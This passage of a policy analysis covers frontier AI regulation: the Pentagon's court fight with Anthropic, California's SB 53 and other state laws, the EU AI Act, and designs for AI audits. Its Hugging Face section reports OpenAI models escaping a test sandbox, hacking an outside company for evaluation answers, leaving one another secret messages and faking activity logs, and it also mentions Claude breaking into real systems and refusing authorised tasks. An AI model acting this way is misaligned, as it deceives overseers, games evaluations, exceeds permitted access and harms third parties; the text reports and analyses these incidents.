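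*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

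Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes. On 9 March Anthropic challenged one designation in court in California and the other in Washington, D.C.

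Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also held that the designation under the first statute was unlawful and arbitrary. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after taking two of the three measures under review. Officials mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyers eventually stopped claiming that it could. Lin thought the company could easily have corrected this mistake if officials had asked beforehand.

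The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and its lawyers offered no evidence that those tests would miss deliberate sabotage. As with Fable 5, the government had a testing process but acted without relying on it.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result, voting two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks it considered necessary and authorised. The legal test depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Katsas also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to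 Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited past refusals by Claude, which Anthropic had since fixed, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the statute covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reported.

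The appeals court majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the two cases involved different statutes. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because Lin accepted Anthropic's claims about free speech and fair procedure and the appeals court rejected similar ones. They differ partly because Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went much further than a decision about what the Pentagon buys.

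The government's position is strongest on that narrower decision. An army cannot sensibly depend on a supplier that might refuse a lawful order in wartime. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The argument does not justify Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, an order the government's own lawyers conceded had no basis in any statute.

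Both rulings remain in effect. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in their work for the department, but other agencies may still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by 5 December.

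Anthropic got far more from the courts here than from the Commerce Department in June. It eventually saw the evidence against it, and Lin struck down both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin had blocked the measures while the case was pending, but her final ruling took more than five months. In the other case, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation because it was reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. Some judges will probably take the same view if a developer challenges a testing order issued on national security grounds.

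### The charge of de facto licensing

In August, Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events, together with the unpublished framework, amount to licensing that Congress never authorized. In his view, no single step creates such a system, but developers now understand that they need approval. He made the same argument in Lawfare in October. Londoño, from the opposite end of the political spectrum, had already called voluntary testing a licensing system in disguise.

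The description was accurate for a few weeks. Fable 5 could not return until Lutnick approved it, and OpenAI waited for permission to release GPT-5.6 broadly. The article overstates the conflict when it calls the order against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the June executive order. That order's disclaimer about licensing covers only its own section and does not affect export law. But a developer deciding whether to provide a model for review will care more about what the government did to Anthropic than about the disclaimer's scope.

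It is harder to know whether developers still need permission, because no company appears to have refused a review or released a model against officials' wishes. The framework's secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell whether developers cooperate because they find the reviews useful or because they are afraid.

The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. A president could approve a competitor's model while holding up a critic's, or name one political party a "trusted partner" to give it early access to a powerful model before an election. Lin's finding of retaliation makes these hypothetical examples less far-fetched, because it concerned the same administration and company only a few months earlier. The finding doesn't show that the June order was also retaliation. The Commerce Department had a separate reason to act, and Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent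 helped calm the dispute, according to Axios. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Few of these critics oppose all government power to stop a model. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but under clear rules and without favouritism. Anthropic asked for a statutory process on the day of the shutdown and later drafted the AEGIS Act to create one.

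The executive branch could fix part of the problem by itself. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security publish a temporary export control with technical thresholds, so every developer would know which models concern the government. That would treat companies equally and give them some warning, though it would not settle whether remote access is an export.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It would apply those protections to any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the government cites.

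## What binding laws have achieved in US states and the European Union

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have. Supporters of a federal statute expect such laws to change what developers do, while opponents expect them mainly to produce paperwork. As of 5 December 2026, only the Californian and European laws were in force, and the EU could not punish developers for breaking its rules until August. The evidence is therefore limited, but it includes a serious incident that California's reporting rules did not cover.

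### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The new law took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

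A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles models that only its own staff use. The law doesn't set a standard for any of these, so a company that seldom uses outside assessors could probably comply by saying so. A company that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

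When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than even the smallest of them takes in per day.

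### The New York and Illinois laws

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

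The amendment brought the act much closer to SB 53. It adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Some differences remain. New York requires a company's plan to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*), and companies must report an incident within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations, so New York could tighten vague duties without passing another law. The office will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

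Illinois went further on audits on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish plans or undergo audits until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether a company has met its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass easily.

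Other states may follow. A bill in the New York State Senate would have an outside verifier check whether large developers follow their plans, though it does not appear to have become law. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes two laws on AI auditing that Newsom signed in September 2026. One sets up a register of AI auditors, whose duties begin in 2029, and the other directs a state agency to write rules for independent verification organizations. Both laws regulate the auditors but do not add an audit requirement to SB 53.

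### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates many kinds of AI, and its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model from theft. The duty to test is an important difference from SB 53, which requires a company to describe and follow its own approach to assessing risk.

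Companies can show that they comply with the act by following a code of practice that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but it must still meet the act's duties. Signatories must send their safety plans to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

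These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), so a company that ignored the rules in the first year ran little immediate risk.

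The AI Office can now demand documents from a provider. If those don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if they need it. The Commission can then order the provider to reduce a risk and, in a serious case, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Providers can be fined for refusing access to a model as well as for breaking the main rules. Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million.

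The EU has since amended the act to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules will now apply from December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring, and from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement for general-purpose models still began on time.

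| Law | Takes effect | Safety plan | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish in detail and follow | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
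| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with plans and audits from 2028 | Publish and follow | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Send to the AI Office, under the code | Without undue delay | Outside evaluators in many cases, under the code | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher |

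### Safety plans before and after the laws

The most visible result is that the leading developers now publish safety plans, but most did so before any law required it. Several have published plans voluntarily since 2023 and expanded them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In SB 53, California's legislature called such plans an "industry best practice" but said some companies' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covered state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest had failed, while those that became law mostly copied existing industry practice.

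*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety plans on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The plans scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the plans would have scored only 52 per cent.

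That study appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it records what companies did voluntarily. It measured the quality of the plans, not whether companies followed them or complied with any law. Repeating the study would be the most direct way to find out whether the laws have improved the plans, but nobody appears to have done so.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) provides the next best evidence. The institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller plans as the American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws had some influence, and the link is clear for Anthropic, which wrote a separate compliance plan for California. But the institute concluded that the plans had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly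 independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

The same index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 may have made this slightly more likely, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own plan has a reason to remove firm promises from it. Competition could explain the retreat just as well, and nobody has shown which mattered more. Either way, a law that holds companies to their own promises needs to set a minimum standard for those promises.

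SB 53 did add some new duties. Companies must now report certain incidents, send the state summaries of internal risks, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. It is hard to tell how well this works because the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, and lawmakers may receive versions with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised annual summaries of incidents in 2027.

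### A disputed breach in February 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, argued that OpenAI's own plan required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had not put them in place.

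OpenAI replied that the group had misread the plan. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, though it admitted that the plan's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have brought a case over the release. His office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

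Both sides of the debate can cite this episode. Under SB 53, a broken promise of this kind could lead to a fine, when before it would have been little more than an embarrassment. But the dispute was over the meaning of a sentence OpenAI itself had written, and it did little to establish whether the model was safe to release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

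The state also had no routine way to check who was right. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The dispute fits that prediction well, because an outside group compared OpenAI's plan with its published safety report.

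### The Hugging Face hack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much harder test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally prevent this. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetches software. They found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the hacking evaluation. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

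METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53, according to the state. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

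- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines much as the FRONTIER Act does, materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

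Nobody was hurt, which rules out the first and third, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth is less clear than Snow's answer suggests. The test was designed to measure hacking, so a model that fakes its activity logs during it is arguably deceiving its developer in a way the test was not meant to provoke. The state would still have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could dispute. The legislature could remove the doubt by making any unauthorised attack on an outside company reportable.

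OpenAI asked for something similar on 21 August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers watch for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Its request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and no such amendment appears to have passed.

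Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. His claim is reasonable because the vetoed bill defined incidents to include a model acting by itself in ways no user had asked for, if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, though an auditor might not have noticed the flaw in OpenAI's test environment.

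The European code of practice seems to fit better, since it asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI said the attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so its lawyers could dispute how far the duty extended. There is no public sign of whether OpenAI filed a report with the AI Office.

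Most of what the public knows about the hack therefore comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published its own account and let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. The two groups could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May. They also agreed not to study how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded, which are the things a regulator would most want to know.

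### Investigations and fines

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack and, at the end of September 2026, served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), refers to California's laws in general and does not accuse the company of violating SB 53. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

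Other attorneys general are relying on older laws. A coalition of them told OpenAI in a letter that its conduct may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter gives some support to opponents of new mandates, who say existing law already covers AI. But the coalition acted after OpenAI chose to disclose an attack, and it might never have written to a company that kept quiet.

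As of 5 December 2026, no developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53, and the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act. The lack of fines is weak evidence about EU enforcement, because the Commission had held the power to impose them for only four months. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into sexualised images produced with Grok, xAI's chatbot, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

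California has imposed no penalties under SB 53 in eleven months, which could mean that companies are complying or that the state cannot tell whether they are. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The New York and Illinois laws are so new that only their wording can be judged. Illinois will provide the first real evidence on compulsory audits, but probably not before late 2028.

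### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of a government department and tests models that developers agree to share. It cannot force a developer to share a model, fine a company or delay a release. In April 2024 Politico reported that several developers had not yet given the institute the early access they had promised. Cooperation later improved, and by the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models.

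This work has produced the kind of information that American state laws do not require anyone to collect. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the safeguards were getting stronger. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Its 2026 tests of Anthropic's Mythos gave the public a specific measure of what the model could do to a corporate network. A Californian official reading a safety plan would have learned only how Anthropic intended to measure this.

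The British results show that a government can learn a lot about models without a statute if it employs good testers and companies cooperate. They don't show what would happen if a company refused, or if it withheld the one model that worried its own staff. California's SB 53 gives developers a small extra reason to cooperate with the British institute, which has no power to compel them. The law requires a report for each new model that states how far outside evaluators were involved, so a developer can include its work with the institute, while a company that shut out every outside tester would have to disclose that.

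## Whether audits find what matters, and who should carry them out

The British institute can examine only what developers agree to show it, and most outside assessors in the United States are in the same position. Supporters of compulsory audits think this is the main fault in the present system. A developer knows far more than anyone else about how its models behave, how well it protects them and what its staff use them for. It also gains from releasing models early, which gives it a reason to interpret doubtful test results favourably. If an assessor working by invitation finds something embarrassing, the developer can stop inviting it.

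*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most outside assessors could use a model only as an ordinary customer does. A few had more access, usually under private contracts that let the developer influence the timing, scope and what the assessor could publish. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from an audit requirement, but the paper's description fits the terms that METR has disclosed for its own work.

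Outsiders can help even when a company is trying to be thorough. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did during tests, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, its staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's request alone led to the discovery of the fourth case, but METR had no right to the transcripts, and Anthropic could have refused.

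Opponents can answer that a market for audits might grow without a law. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products because many customers avoid uncertified goods, and Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's. But the companies that volunteer are probably the ones with the least to hide. A legal duty to be audited matters most when a company doesn't want an auditor or changes its mind about having one, though it does not by itself stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor.

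### Inspectors, licensed auditors and a common fund

Government inspectors could use classified intelligence and would not depend on developers for their income. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private profession built from scratch. But agencies would first need security clearances and working arrangements for sharing what they know.

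Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists. CAISI's budget of up to $10 million is a reason to share that doubt. If a skilled tester costs $300,000 a year with overheads, the budget would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. A team of that size can test individual models well, but it could hardly audit how five large companies run themselves while also evaluating Chinese models and writing standards. The Federation of American Scientists favours using federally funded research centres, partly because these centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

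Licensed private auditors, the choice in the FRONTIER Act, could probably pay specialists better. Brundage and colleagues also like that private auditing keeps one more power over AI out of the government's hands, although they want officials to set the rules and punish careless work. Private auditors' main weaknesses, which Sexton identified, are poorer access to classified information and dependence on developers' fees.

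A common fund would keep the private auditors but change who hires them. Every large developer would pay into the fund, and a public body would choose each company's auditor and pay a fixed fee. If each annual audit cost $5 million, five developers would contribute $25 million a year in total. A company that only just counts as very large under the FRONTIER Act spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so its $5 million share would be about 0.15 per cent of that. A compulsory levy would need a statute, but the companies that signed the September accord could set up a voluntary fund to pay the external auditors they have promised to hire.

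| Design | Access | Expertise | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | As the statute allows, with classified intelligence | Specialists are hard to hire and keep | Free of developers' money, but open to pressure from the White House | Taxpayers pay |
| Licensed auditors whom the developer hires | As the statute allows, though classified material is harder to get | Easier to hire, but few firms exist | The auditor needs the client's fees | Each developer pays its own auditor |
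| Private auditors with a common fund | The same | The same | The developer cannot choose or dismiss its auditor, but the public body could show favouritism | Developers pay a levy, which also covers running the fund |

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit by a firm that they hired and paid themselves. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these rules, some auditors evidently skipped measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking all the measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000.

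Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. They put about half of these, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
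- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Toward the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

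The new rules made such false readings about 80 per cent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings), with most of the drop at the dirtiest plants. Plants had good reason to respond, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of them in the year before the study.

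Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Some cheating also continued. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

The conflict of interest would be much the same in AI, but repeat checks would be harder to do. A second tester can rerun a hacking test on the same model, but no instrument measures whether a company's directors take warnings seriously. Assigning auditors at random would also help less, because very few organisations could audit a frontier developer, while Gujarat had 34 audit firms working in the second year.

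Even so, repeat checks would suit a small government office. If five companies needed a licensed auditor under the FRONTIER Act, they would generate at least ten reports a year, and CAISI could repeat the tests in two of them. That seems feasible even on its present budget, and the auditors would not know in advance which two it would choose.

### Delegated checks on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' own employees check parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, whose new flight-control software could push the plane's nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the model for 20 months.

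Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to the software in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. They found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. They also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which about four in ten of the employees working on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. Later in 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer chooses for this work.

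Brundage and colleagues conclude that letting companies certify themselves creates a dangerous conflict of interest. American aviation, backed by mandatory incident reports and the threat of criminal charges, still kept a strong safety record through many years of delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees. Delegation was most dangerous where the FAA knew too little to question what Boeing told it. An AI developer's internal safety team is in much the same position as the Boeing employees who did this work. An outside auditor has more freedom but may feel some of the same pressure if its client can replace it.

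### Inspecting the accountants

Financial auditing is the closest precedent for a system in which clients pay licensed auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limited the other services auditors can sell their clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Companies continued to pay their own auditors. Congress did not make companies change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked it to.

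The board's inspections seem to have improved audits. Some foreign governments refused for years to let the American inspectors in. In a 2016 study of foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in those countries with auditors open to inspection. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

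Inspections have not made all audits reliable. The board's staff reported that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The staff choose many audits for review because those audits look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors. It would improve on licensing alone, but an AI auditor in a market of five large developers might still depend on a single client for most of its income. This is now much less of a problem in accounting, where a big firm has thousands of clients and can withstand losing one. The case for a common fund is therefore stronger in AI than in accounting.

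### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

METR's work in 2026 is the closest thing so far to a frontier AI audit. METR first ran a pilot on the dangers of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

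In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer never intended. The three METR researchers worked only from the company's internal report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but not whether Anthropic had run its tests as described. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing.

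Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the company's conclusion would have missed most of this. These findings also matter for the next model, because an argument that rests on limited abilities gets weaker as the models improve.

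METR had much more access for a second assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over about 11 weeks, its staff analysed internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the company's public report understated the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate mainly covers well-specified tasks, and METR's staff disagreed about some of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer has an interest in deciding that its models are below such a threshold.

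Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the ones that mattered most to its conclusions about risk (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup might help others go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from the government. A statute could require the auditor to send officials the full report.

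Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR shares a research centre with some laboratory staff, has disclosed strong social ties between its employees and laboratory employees, and works at Anthropic only as long as the company allows it. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers give it free use of their models. Its willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is some evidence that it can be independent in practice. It is harder to answer Gyges's point that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything.

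Anthropic has since given METR researchers employee-level access, and has compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people could still investigate a few questions well if they were free to choose them.

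### The OpenAI dismissals

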